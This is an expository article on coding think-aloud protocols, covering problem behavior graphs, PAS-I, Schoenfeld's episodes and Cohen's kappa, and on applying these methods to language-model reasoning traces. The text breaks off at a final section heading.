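# Problem behavior graphs and episode coding applied to the reasoning traces of language models

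## Think-aloud protocols, reasoning traces and what coding them involves

Psychologists use protocol analysis to study how people solve problems. A researcher asks someone to talk while working on a problem, transcribes the talk, and then codes the transcript by following written rules to assign each piece to a category or a place in a diagram. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon coded transcripts as problem behavior graphs, which are diagrams of the states a solver passes through, including returns to earlier ones. Alan Schoenfeld, who studied people doing mathematics, divided their work into episodes, each devoted to one kind of activity, such as reading the problem or checking a result. Since 2025, researchers have applied both ideas to the long texts that some language models generate before answering.

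Researchers use the codings mainly to find out how a model gets from question to answer, including how often it tries a second approach and how often it abandons one and backtracks. Whether the text describes the process that produced the answer is a separate, disputed question.

### Think-aloud protocols

A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) uses the example of architects to explain why such transcripts are needed. An architect who explains a design afterwards has to reconstruct the process from memory, and may tidy the account to fit the formal methods taught in training. Sketches and plans are products of the thinking and show very little of the process. The researcher Ronald Hamel therefore had architects think aloud into a tape recorder while they designed a play facility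 for children. In one fragment, an architect considers a water tap, wonders whether children would want something they could play with, switches to a tub, worries about the mess in winter and puts off the decision.

Hamel started from a model of design as a repeating cycle of analyzing a problem, proposing a solution, implementing it and evaluating it. He used the model to write a coding scheme that listed the actions in each part of the cycle, and then sorted the transcript fragments. He found clear cycles in the transcripts. Because he had set the categories before sorting, the transcripts could at least in principle have failed to fit them.

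Protocols also show differences in how people reach the same answer. Van Someren and colleagues gave two psychology students a puzzle about a family whose ages add up to 80. Both solved it, one by using letters for the ages and writing equations. A researcher who had only their correct answers could not tell whether they had worked in the same way.

Getting people to keep talking takes some effort. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) told 640 participants to try to say everything that went through their minds during an arithmetic game. Software monitored their speech and, every 20 seconds, prompted anyone who had gone too quiet. Even so, the researchers excluded 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

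The method became less common in cognitive science largely because coding is slow. Classic studies had one participant or a handful, but the field moved to large samples. Speech recognition and language models have made large think-aloud studies practical, and there is some evidence that the transcripts are worth collecting. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) describes an automated search for computational models of human decisions. When the researchers added think-aloud transcripts to the behavioral data, the search produced models that predicted better and were also of a different kind.

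### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, or by further training on high-quality worked solutions. The traces that researchers have coded most closely come from DeepSeek-R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

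Reasoning traces clearly resemble think-aloud protocols. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, point to phrases such as "Hmmm" and "Let me check", and to the way the model restates the problem, considers an approach, calculates, tries something else when stuck, and checks. They argue that a trace is in one respect easier to code than human speech, because it is already divided into sentences and paragraphs. But they found that labels were sometimes harder to choose because traces are much more fine-grained than speech.

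Human protocols and model traces differ in ways that their similar wording hides. A person's speech accompanies their thinking, whereas a language model produces each new word from the text so far, so its trace is part of the material from which it produces the answer. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, applied a list of 28 cognitive elements to 192,000 model traces and 1,346 human protocols. Nearly every element appeared in the model traces. But people who were getting a problem wrong became incoherent and commented more on their own state of knowledge, while the models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) similarly reports that when a model had to continue a student's spoken reasoning, its imitations were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. The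 resemblance is a good reason to try the old coding schemes on model traces, but it is weak evidence that similar processes produce both kinds of text.

### Which models' traces are open

Researchers can only code text they can obtain. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read every word it generates. DeepSeek also supplies the text through its hosted service. According to *Thinking Mode*, its guide for programmers, the V4 models return the chain of thought (another name for the trace) in a separate field from the answer.

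The large American companies do not release the raw reasoning traces of their main models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 of November 2026, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but by default the recent models return an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, both as of June 2026, also describe summaries that users can get in place of the original. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is an exception, as a user points out in the thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* on the company's developer forum.

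AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that Anthropic encrypts the text to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. Encryption is meant to stop outsiders from copying a model's abilities without its safeguards.

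Summaries of reasoning traces are poorly suited to this kind of research because they are likely to omit the abandoned attempts and second thoughts that a coder wants to count. Final answers are even less suitable. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, coded the output of 15 models, including three proprietary reasoning models for which they had only the answers. Text labeled Explore, for tentative search, made up between 9 and 14 percent of the output of the seven open reasoning models. For the three proprietary models it was under 1 percent, about the same as for most of the ordinary models without a reasoning stage. Because the answers show only how a model such as OpenAI's o3-mini presents a solution, that figure doesn't measure how much it explored beforehand. Findings from trace coding are therefore about DeepSeek-R1,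 Qwen3 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and other open models, and outsiders cannot directly check how far they hold for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### A constructed example

The trace below is an invented example, not a model's output, and later sections code it in several ways. The task comes from the Game of 24, which Wurgaft and colleagues also used. The player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24, using each number exactly once. The numbers here are 4, 7, 8 and 8.

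(1) "I need to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8."

(2) "Let me try 8 × 4 = 32."

(3) "32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over."

(4) "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1."

(5) "8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7."

(6) "7 − 1 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24."

(7) "Check: each number is used once."

The solution, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 = 24, is correct. Real traces are far longer. On the competition problems that Li, Fan and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem.

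### The choices in a coding

A coder first has to choose a unit. The example has seven sentences but only five arithmetic operations, two of them in sentence 6, and a coder who worked by paragraph might treat it all as one unit. Sentences are convenient because software can split them. A step, meaning one operation or idea, is often closer to what the researcher cares about, but coders must then agree on where each step begins. Li, Zhang and colleagues labeled both paragraphs and sentences because a model may spend several paragraphs checking a result and make plans along the way, and a single label would miss either the checking or the planning. Li, Fan and colleagues labeled only sentences, to make models easier to compare, and described this as a trade-off. The choice of unit also affects the proportions a study reports. If a third of the sentences in a trace are checks and those sentences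 are short, checks make up much less than a third of the text.

The researcher next chooses the categories, either taking them from a theory, as Hamel did, or building them up from the traces. A scheme can have a few broad categories, like the eight in Li, Fan and colleagues, or many narrow ones, like the 28 in Li, Kargupta and colleagues. Categories made for people may also need an addition when applied to models. Li, Fan and colleagues added a label to Schoenfeld's scheme for the point at which a solver commits to a final answer, because developers train models to deliver the answer in a set format.

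The written guide defines each category, gives examples and settles doubtful cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues had two team members code five traces with a draft guide, revised the unclear parts, and then trained three annotators to code the rest. When they tried language models as coders, GPT-4.1 matched the human label for 44 percent of paragraphs without the guide and 74 percent with it. A guide can also partly determine the results in advance. Under theirs, annotators label each paragraph General, Explore or Verify, but typically use General only for the first attempt at a solution and give later paragraphs one of the other two labels. A model that keeps writing after its first attempt will therefore score high on exploring or verifying almost regardless of what it writes.

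The coder may be a person or a model, but a model is much faster. The two human coders in the study by Wurgaft and colleagues took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 transcripts. At that pace, all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the full set in under two hours for $74. Researchers usually have people label a small part of the material, then treat those labels as correct (gold labels) when choosing a model to label the rest. Li, Fan and colleagues tested four models against 7,067 human-labeled sentences, chose GPT-5, and had it label all 410,991 sentences.

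The last choice is the form of the result, and it is the most important one for studying backtracking. A sequence of labels is simple to produce and count, and it yields a transition matrix, a table of how often each label follows each other label. A graph takes more work to code, because the coder has to decide for every unit which earlier state it continues from. In the graphs of Wurgaft and colleagues, each node is a state of the game (the set of numbers still available), and each edge is an operation leading from one state to another.

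Only a graph shows branching and backtracking directly. Branching means opening more than one continuation from the same state. Backtracking means leaving the current line of work and resuming from an earlier state. A label such as Explore marks a sentence as tentative but doesn't record where the new attempt starts, so a reader can at best infer from a sequence of labels that the solver went back. Some studies use "backtracking" more loosely. Li, Kargupta and colleagues define it as revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning, which would include a solver who fixes a slip in the previous line and carries on.

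### Cohen's kappa

If two people code the same trace with the same guide and disagree often, the labels tell us little about the trace. The obvious measure is the share of units on which they agree, but coders agree on some units by luck, particularly when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose that coders A and B each sort 100 sentences into "check" and "other", with these invented results:

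| | B: check | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: other | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 65 = 85 of the 100 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each coder assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Both would say "check" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both would say "other" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

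Now suppose checks are rare. A finds 10, B finds 9, and they have only 2 in common. They still agree on 85 sentences out of 100, since both say "other" for 83. But chance agreement has risen to 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.828, and kappa falls to about 0.13. Raw agreement is 85 percent even though the coders rarely pick out the same checks. This matters for traces because the sentences of most interest, the doubts and changes of direction, are often a small minority.

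A high kappa means that the coders apply the guide in the same way, but they may share a mistake, and the guide's boundaries between categories may be wrong. Kappa also requires both coders to have labeled the same units, so it can't be used to compare whole graphs, where one coder may draw a state that the other leaves out. Wurgaft and colleagues instead used graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns one coder's graph into the other's. They divided it by the sum of the larger node count and the larger edge count to make long and short searches comparable. A value of 0 means the graphs are identical, and higher values mean less agreement.

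## How Newell and Simon built a problem behavior graph

Newell and Simon drew problem behavior graphs to test their theory that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching. In such a search, a person tries a step, considers where it leads, and backs up if the result looks bad. They believed that to explain how someone solved a particular problem, a researcher had to write a computer program that solved it through the same steps. They drew the graph from a think-aloud protocol to record the person's steps, so that they could check the program against them.

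Their most detailed analysis, in the 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, covers one student's 20 minutes of work on one puzzle and runs to 95 pages. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, considers it still the upper limit of what anyone has achieved in explaining a single piece of problem solving. The puzzle is an addition in which letters stand for digits:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
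  ------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and the instructions give D = 5.

### States, operators and problem spaces

A state of knowledge is what the solver knows about the problem at a given moment. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article with the same title as the book, Simon and Newell count something as known if the solver can retrieve it in a fraction of a second. After one step of the puzzle, for example, the solver knows that D is 5, T is 0, and 1 is carried into the second column from the right.

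An operator is a mental step that turns one state of knowledge into another, usually by adding or changing only a small part. The overall goal is a state that includes the answer. People also set smaller goals along the way, such as finding the value of R, and an analyst can record these as part of the state.

The problem space consists of all the states a person could be in, together with the operators that lead from one to another. It belongs to the person and may differ from the problem as an outsider would describe it. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, give a simplified problem space for the student in the 95-page analysis, whom they call S3. In it, S3 can know seven kinds of thing: that a letter equals a digit, that S3 is assuming it does, or that a letter or carry is odd, even, greater than a digit, smaller than a digit, or possibly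 equal to one. There are four operators:

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Process a column | Works out what a column implies about its letters and carries |
| Assign a value | Picks a digit for a letter or carry, as an assumption |
| Generate values | Lists the digits a letter or carry could have |
| Test a digit | Checks whether a letter is allowed to have a certain digit |

Even a small puzzle has a large problem space. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters, and Simon and Newell estimate that someone testing five a minute would need a month. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. Protocols suggest that a person visits about ten states a minute, so the solver can visit only a tiny part of the space, which the problem behavior graph records.

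### From transcript to graph

The analyst first cuts the transcript into short numbered phrases, each about a single topic. S3's phrases are mostly a few words long and are numbered past 280. Waterman and Newell justify this by arguing that people attend to one thing at a time, so a person who keeps talking as instructed will have only one topic to comment on.

The next step is to infer the problem space from the person's vocabulary. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, does this for a nine-year-old he calls Cathy, who is solving a puzzle in which three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds have to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Cathy used almost no main verb except "sail" and talked about little except the men and the boat. VanLehn therefore defined her states by which bank each man and the boat were on, and gave her one operator, sailing a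 permitted group of passengers from one bank to the other. He admits that she could have had more in mind, such as the total weight on each bank, but he left it out because she never mentioned it and the simpler description was enough.

Operators should also recur, because a list with a new operator for every phrase would only paraphrase the transcript. The textbook chapter *Protocol Analysis* uses a puzzle in which the solver must find a nine-letter word in a grid. When the solver looks for a plausible ending and settles on "-ER", that is one step, and looking for another ending later applies the same operator.

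After defining the problem space, the analyst codes each phrase as a piece of knowledge, the use of an operator, or both. Van Someren and colleagues point out that people tend to state their conclusions without saying how they reached them, so the analyst often has to infer which operator could have produced a result. Some phrases do not appear in the graph.

By convention, each node in a problem behavior graph stands for a state of knowledge, and each arrow leaving it stands for an operator the person applied to that state. Time runs from left to right and then down the page. If the person returns to an earlier state, the analyst draws that state again as a new node lower down and continues to the right from there, so a state has one node for every visit. If the person then repeats an operator, the analyst draws a second arrow with the same label from the redrawn state.

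Waterman and Newell also use an inverted version, in which nodes stand for operators with their inputs and outputs, and the lines between them stand for states. It holds the same information, but anyone comparing node counts needs to know which version each graph uses.

### The opening of DONALD + GERALD

The columns are numbered from the right, so column 1 is D + D = T and column 2 is L + L = R. S3's first moves, after some remarks about the rules, are as follows:

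| Phrases | What S3 says, in brief | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Each D is 5 | Knowledge: D = 5 |
| 7 | So T is zero | Process column 1: T = 0, carry 1 |
| 8–19 | Writes this down, looks for another T, notices the A's, L's and R's | No place in the graph |
| 20–22 | Two L's equal an R, and there is a 1 to carry, so R is odd | Process column 2: R is odd |
| 23–25 | Two numbers added together are even, and the 1 makes it odd | Process column 2 again: R is odd |

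In the simplified graph this becomes:

```
D = 5 --column 1--> T = 0, carry 1 --column 2--> R is odd
                          |
                    T = 0, carry 1 --column 2--> R is odd
```

By phrase 22, S3 has already concluded that R is odd. In phrases 23 to 25, S3 goes over the reason, and the analyst codes this as starting again from the state before the conclusion. The vertical line marks this return. The analyst has to read S3 a little charitably, because S3 says that "any two numbers" add up to an even number, which is false in general but true of a number added to itself, as in this column.

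S3 went back without hitting an obstacle, so a count of the returns in this graph would include one that S3 made only to justify a correct result. To count abandoned attempts, a researcher also has to check what the solver knew just before each return.

The values of E and R follow from the two leftmost columns. Column 5 is O + E = O. Adding E and any carry leaves O unchanged, so E and the carry must total 0 or 10. T is already 0, so E must be 9, with a carry of 1 into column 5 and a carry of 1 out to column 6. Column 6 is then 5 + G + 1 = R. G is at least 1, so R is at least 7. Since R is odd and 9 is taken, R is 7 and G is 1.

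An error-free solver could continue by always taking the column with the fewest unknowns, and would find A = 4 and L = 8 without guessing, leaving only 6, 3 and 2 for N, B and O. Simon and Newell report that people do assign the digits in roughly this order. They also point out that an error-free solver would never need to take back an assignment, so people back up because they make mistakes, not because the puzzle requires it.

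S3 made an error at phrase 35, concluding from column 6 that G had to be even. A 1 is carried into that column and G is odd, but S3's conclusion would follow if nothing were carried. About 200 phrases into the session, S3 was still trying out R as 9. The graph includes such errors because a state of knowledge contains whatever the solver takes to be true.

The constructed Game of 24 trace fits the same conventions, with the numbers still available as the state:

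```
4,7,8,8 --8×4--> 7,8,32 --32−8--> 7,24
   |
4,7,8,8 --8÷8--> 1,4,7 --7−1--> 4,6 --6×4--> 24
```

The solver returns to the starting position at sentence 4, "Wait, maybe use the 8s to make 1." The sentence doesn't mention that position, but a coder can infer the return because no other state visited so far contains two 8s. Sentence 6 gives two arrows because it contains two operations. Sentence 7, the check, gives none unless the coder adds an operator for testing. The starting state now has two different arrows leaving it, so this graph shows branching as well as backtracking. S3's opening has a return but no branching, since both arrows lead to the same result.

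The shape of a graph may also reflect the limits of a person's memory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players explore one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, then return to the position on the board and start another line, which produces a graph with few side branches. Simon and Newell argue that the rules of chess don't force this shape. It would be more efficient to keep a list of promising positions and always explore the best one next, but a person can't hold such a list in short-term memory. On problems where the current state is written down, people mostly continue from where they are and go back only when they are in serious trouble. If memory limits produce these shapes, there is little reason to expect them from a language model, which has its earlier text available as it writes.

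### Reproducing the moves with a production system

Newell and Simon also wanted to explain the path that the graph describes. For each operator, the analyst looks for what all the states in which the person used it have in common. This shared feature becomes the condition of a rule, or production, of the form "if this condition holds, apply this operator". An ordered list of such rules is a production system. A computer runs it by carrying out the first rule whose condition fits the current state, then repeating this with the new state.

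Waterman and Newell show four of the rules for S3. In ordinary words, they are:

- If a letter or carry has a value, find a column that contains it and process that column.
- If the goal is to find the value of one letter, find a column that contains it and process that column.
- If the goal is to find the values of a set of letters, pick one and make its value the goal.
- If a letter has turned out to equal a digit, test whether the digit is allowed.

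At the start, the state contains D = 5 and the goal of finding the other letters. The first rule leads to column 1, which gives T = 0 and a carry of 1. The fourth rule tests the zero and accepts it. The first rule then applies to T, but no other column contains a T. The third rule picks R, and the second finds R in column 2 and processes that column, which shows that R is odd. This sequence matches S3's path as far as phrase 22, and it even accounts for some phrases that don't appear in the graph, such as the search for another T.

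The four rules don't reproduce the return, which would take one more rule to recognize the need to repeat column 2 and others to carry out the repetition. But all the solvers whose protocols the researchers had analyzed by hand had a rule for one kind of return, in which the solver finds that a fact is contradicted and then rejects the earlier fact it came from.

A production system can fit a protocol perfectly without explaining anything, because the analyst could write a separate rule for every node, with the whole state as its condition and the person's next step as its action. Analysts therefore have to judge the fit against the number of rules. According to Ohlsson, they look at the ratio of rules to states and the proportion of steps that the rules cover, among other things.

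Comparing the rules with the graph requires some decisions, because the rules may call for small steps that the person never mentioned, and may leave a result open where the person stated one. Waterman and Newell planned a program that would sort the cases into three kinds. The rules and the graph would be identical if both gave T = 0. They would be consistent if the rules processed column 2 but couldn't compute a value and the graph had "R is odd". The match would fail if the rules gave T = 0 and the graph had T = 6.

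Even a single operator was difficult to reproduce. S3's use of the column-processing operator gave a table of 70 inputs and outputs. Earlier hand analyses had produced two different programs for this operator, and neither fit the whole table.

### PAS-I

Because hand analysis was slow, Waterman and Newell wrote a program, Protocol Analysis System I (PAS-I), to do part of it. They also hoped that fixed rules would be more objective than an analyst's judgment. PAS-I took a transcript that a person had already cut into single-topic phrases and produced a problem behavior graph. The researchers also had to supply the problem space and a grammar for the kinds of things people say about these puzzles.

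PAS-I worked in four stages:

1. The Linguistic Processor looked for key words and translated each phrase into one or more formal statements. "Each D is 5" became a statement that D equals 5. "Then this will be 7" became a statement that some unknown letter equals 7.
2. The Semantic Processor combined statements from neighboring phrases and grouped them around operators. If one phrase gave G as 1 and the next mentioned a 2, it concluded that G had to be 1 or 2.
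3. The Group Processor filled in what was missing, including unknown letters and whole steps that the person hadn't mentioned.
4. The graph generator added each completed step to the end of the graph, or moved back to an earlier node if there was a contradiction.

The last two stages ran in a loop because the program needed an up-to-date graph to estimate what the person knew when the program interpreted the next phrase.

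Most of the inference took place in the third stage, which relied on the principles that every piece of knowledge comes from some operator and stays available once the person has it. In one example, the program has to work out how a person arrived at R = 7. The result could have come from column 6 if G were 2, or from column 2, with a carry of 1, if the person had assumed that L was 3. The program compares each explanation with what the person already seems to know and chooses the second, which adds to the graph an assumption about L that the person never voiced.

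The fourth stage determined where the graph turned back. In an artificial example, the solver assumes that L is 3 and gets R = 7 from column 2. Column 6 then gives R = 9, because the example starts from G = 4 and no carry. Since the two values of R contradict each other, the program abandons the assumption about L and everything after it, and the solver then tries L = 2. This is backtracking in the strict sense, but the rule as described applies only to contradictions. S3's second pass over column 2 contradicted nothing, so PAS-I would presumably have added it to the end of the graph, whereas the hand-drawn version shows a return. Two sets of rules for the same kind of graph can therefore give different counts of backtracking for the same transcript.

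PAS-I was also limited to letter arithmetic, and it assumed a problem space typical of adults with a moderately technical education. It could not process remarks like the one in which S3 wondered whether there might be another letter in front of the R. A person had to divide the transcript into phrases and had also resolved ambiguities in it, such as whether the speaker meant "a 6" or "A 6". The program produced the graph but did not search for production rules. It gave one description of each protocol without checking whether another would fit equally well.

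### What the analyst has to supply

A problem behavior graph contains much that is not in the transcript. The analyst chooses the language for describing states, decides which operators exist, and fills gaps with steps that must have happened if the problem space is right. Errors in these choices are hard to see afterwards because every part of the finished graph looks equally definite. The method also assumes that people apply their operators fairly reliably, so that mistakes like S3's about G are rare. Like any coding of verbal reports, it depends on how far the subject's words can be trusted.

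Critics complained that the theory explains behavior only after the analyst has stated the problem space, and doesn't show how the solver arrived at it. Simon and Newell accepted this and described their own answers as fragmentary. They illustrated how much can depend on the choice of problem space with a knockout tennis tournament of 109 players. Someone who tries to find the fewest matches needed by searching the possible pairings will never finish, but the answer is immediately clear to someone who sees that every match eliminates exactly one player, so there must be 108 matches.

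Newell and Simon did reject a stronger version of the complaint, that the real problem solving is over once a person has a problem space. If that were so, people who had solved one puzzle of a certain type would find the next one trivial, since they could reuse the same space. In a series of chess problems or letter puzzles, people still find the later ones difficult. This reply seems sound, but it justifies only the study of search and doesn't explain where the problem space comes from.

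The slow coding that held back think-aloud research in general probably did more damage than the criticism. Ohlsson, who was trained in the method, estimates that analyzing one problem-solving attempt takes 10 to 30 hours, and he needed 46 pages to report on a four-minute protocol of his own. The results were also hard to combine, because different people solve the same problem in different spaces with different rules, and nobody found an equivalent of an average. Ohlsson wrote that by 2012 nobody was turning protocols into problem behavior graphs any more. Researchers who still used protocols mostly assigned phrases to categories and counted them, which discards the order of events that Newell and Simon had valued most.

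### Problems without a fixed problem space

A letter puzzle has a definite starting point, a definite goal and a short list of permitted steps, all of which many other problems lack. *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) tests how much this matters by comparing puzzle protocols with protocols from professional designers. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine for it, and an instructional designer planned a course package. Each designer worked for two to three hours. For the puzzles, Goel recoded S3's protocol and one other from the 1972 book.

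Deductive inference produced 41 percent of the statements in the puzzle protocols and 1.3 percent in the design protocols. The designers relied mainly on adapting examples they remembered. They also decided for themselves when a design was good enough, whereas the puzzle had a right answer. Designers sometimes tried to change the problem to suit a solution they already had in mind, by trying to change what the client expected. DONALD + GERALD doesn't allow the solver to change the problem.

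The last finding is the hardest to represent in a problem behavior graph. An analyst can draw a path only through a fixed problem space, and a designer who renegotiates the requirements changes the goal and the permitted steps along the way. Returns to earlier states may also be less common in design. Goel cites earlier studies in which designers developed their early ideas and seldom discarded them.

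The percentages come from only five people, and the two groups also differed in experience, since the designers were experienced professionals and the puzzle solvers were undergraduates. Goel also coded the puzzles with a reduced version of a scheme made for design. But the gap between 41 and 1.3 percent is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

Defenders of the approach can answer that "ill-structured" is a leftover category. People usually define such problems only by what they lack, so the category shrinks whenever someone describes another of them in terms of states and operators. Simon disputed the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems in 1973, as Goel acknowledges. Van Someren and colleagues show how an architecture problem might be described this way. Their states list the client's requirements and the current features of each room.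 One operator gives a room for folk dancing a floor area of 80 square meters. Two others propose a wooden floor and a ceramic one, and two more calculate the price of each, so the choice of floor would appear as a branch in the graph.

But they made up these operators to illustrate the notation rather than deriving them from an architect's protocol. They warn that a full version would be extremely complex and that the quick glances architects take at their sketches would be hard to model. The example shows that an analyst can write down states and operators for part of a design problem, but not that two analysts would choose the same ones or that those choices would still apply after a client changed their mind.

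Competition mathematics, which supplies many of the traces researchers have coded, has features of both kinds of problem. The answer is right or wrong, as in a letter puzzle, but nobody can list in advance all the steps a solver might take. The rules of the Game of 24 define what counts as a new state, but in a proof or a geometry problem the coder has to decide, and the number of branches and returns will depend on that decision.

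## How Schoenfeld divided problem solving into episodes

Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know why students often fail on problems they know enough mathematics to solve. He argued that they choose an approach too quickly and don't stop when it isn't working. A problem behavior graph doesn't show this well, because the decision to carry on or stop is hard to find among hundreds of small steps. He therefore divided a session into a few long stretches and looked closely at the transitions between them.

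Schoenfeld (1981), in *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving*, set out to describe the "managerial" side of problem solving in experts and novices, and its effect on whether they succeed. His 1985 book, *Mathematical Problem Solving*, made this one part of a larger theory. Kuzle (2011), in a dissertation that adapts the episode scheme, summarizes the theory as having performance depend on four things: the facts and procedures a person knows, general strategies such as working backward, control, and beliefs about mathematics and oneself. The episodes are mainly a way of studying control, which means deciding which knowledge and strategies to use, and when.

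Schoenfeld also had a different aim from Newell and Simon. His *Learning to think mathematically* (1992) points out that their study of symbolic logic excluded anyone who knew what the symbols meant, because they wanted to write programs that could manipulate symbols without understanding them. Mathematics teachers want students to understand what they are doing, including why they chose one approach over another.

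### The six categories

Schoenfeld based his categories on the four phases in George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945): understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Pólya was giving advice, but Schoenfeld needed to describe what people do, including when they work without a clear direction. He therefore made exploration, which has no phase of its own in Pólya, a separate category. The table follows Kuzle's account.

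| Episode | What the solver does | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the problem, aloud or silently | Whether the solver notes the conditions, states the goal and considers what they already know |
| Analysis | Breaks the problem into parts and relates what is given to what is wanted | Which way of looking at the problem the solver chooses |
| Exploration | Searches more loosely, further from the problem as stated | Whether a new approach turns up and the solver pursues it |
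| Planning | Selects steps and a strategy | Whether the plan is well structured |
| Implementation | Carries out the plan | How well the solver does this, and whether they keep track of both the details and the overall progress |
| Verification | Reviews the result and tests it | Whether it meets the requirements of the problem |

The coder answers a fixed set of questions about each episode, which means judging the quality of the work as well as labeling its parts. If two students each spend five minutes on implementation, for example, but only one checks whether the calculation is helping to solve the problem, the labels alone would not show that difference.

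Analysis and exploration are probably the hardest episodes to tell apart, because a solver may simplify the problem in either one. The coder calls this analysis if the solver is trying to understand how the conditions fit together, and exploration if the solver is hoping that something useful will turn up. The solver may never state the purpose, so the coder has to infer it.

The points between episodes, called transitions, matter as much as the episodes. At each transition, the coder checks whether the solver assessed the current state of the solution before choosing a new direction. Kuzle quotes Schoenfeld's view that managerial decisions at these points, or their absence, "will make or break a solution". Kuzle also writes that a transition occurs only when the solver makes such an assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the quotation. To notice a missing assessment, a coder has to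 examine every change of activity, including those the solver doesn't comment on.

Under Schoenfeld's rules, if a solver who is exploring decides to branch off to a new approach, the coder closes the episode, records a transition and opens a second exploration episode. Two consecutive attempts therefore count as separate units even though they have the same label. A scheme that labels sentences one at a time doesn't mark the boundary between them.

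### Timelines of three sessions

Schoenfeld displayed the coded sessions as timelines. Time runs from left to right, each of the six categories has its own row, and bars in a row show when the solver was doing that kind of work. This makes it easy to see how long each activity lasted and how often the solver switched between activities.

Schoenfeld's example of a typical student attempt is a pair of students who read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it for the full 20 minutes, despite clear signs that they were getting nowhere. According to his talk *Learning to Think Mathematically (or like a scientist, or a writer)*, they were trying to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle, and they spent their time calculating an area. When asked at the end how the result would have helped, they couldn't say.

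Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. He estimated that about 60 percent of the attempts followed this pattern of reading, deciding quickly and persisting regardless. He argued that the pattern rarely appears in ordinary schoolwork because students can tell from the context which method to use. Students taking a test on quadratic equations already know they will need the quadratic formula.

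The contrasting timeline shows a mathematician working alone on a difficult two-part problem. He spent more than half of his time trying to understand the problem, and began to implement a solution only when he was sure of the direction. Small inverted triangles above the bars mark where he commented on the state of his solution. At one, he said he didn't know where to start, then spent two minutes on analysis. At another, he said he needed only one particular technique to finish, then carried it out. He had many ideas that would have led nowhere, but he dropped them early and eventually solved the problem.

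A third timeline shows two students after they had taken Schoenfeld's problem-solving course. Students in the course spent about a third of class time working in small groups, and he could ask any group what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first they had no answers, and it took most of a semester before they routinely discussed these questions without him. In the recorded session, the two students' first attempt rested on an unfounded assumption, which they noticed after a few minutes. They spent eight and a half minutes of their second attempt on complicated calculations. Then one of them said they were getting nowhere and should start again, and they soon found a solution. Schoenfeld cared most that by stopping they had left themselves time to succeed. He puts little weight on the success itself, which he thinks depends largely on luck and prior knowledge.

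Schoenfeld answers the objection that the mathematician simply knew more by pointing out that he began with fewer of the relevant facts and procedures readily available than most of the students who tried the same problem, and most of those students failed. This is good evidence that recalled facts don't explain the difference, but a mathematician may also be better at recognizing an unpromising idea, which is itself a kind of knowledge. Schoenfeld acknowledges the general difficulty. When a solver never tries an option, a timeline doesn't show whether they overlooked it or had never heard of it.

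Schoenfeld's students also worked in pairs, while his mathematician worked alone. Scott (1994) used the same arrangement to study novices and experts working on a number-pattern problem. The novices were paired because Schoenfeld had found that working in pairs made students voice their thoughts and made the transcripts easier to divide. But people working together have more reason to comment on their progress, so the pairing is unlikely to explain why the untrained students rarely did so.

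### Agreement between coders

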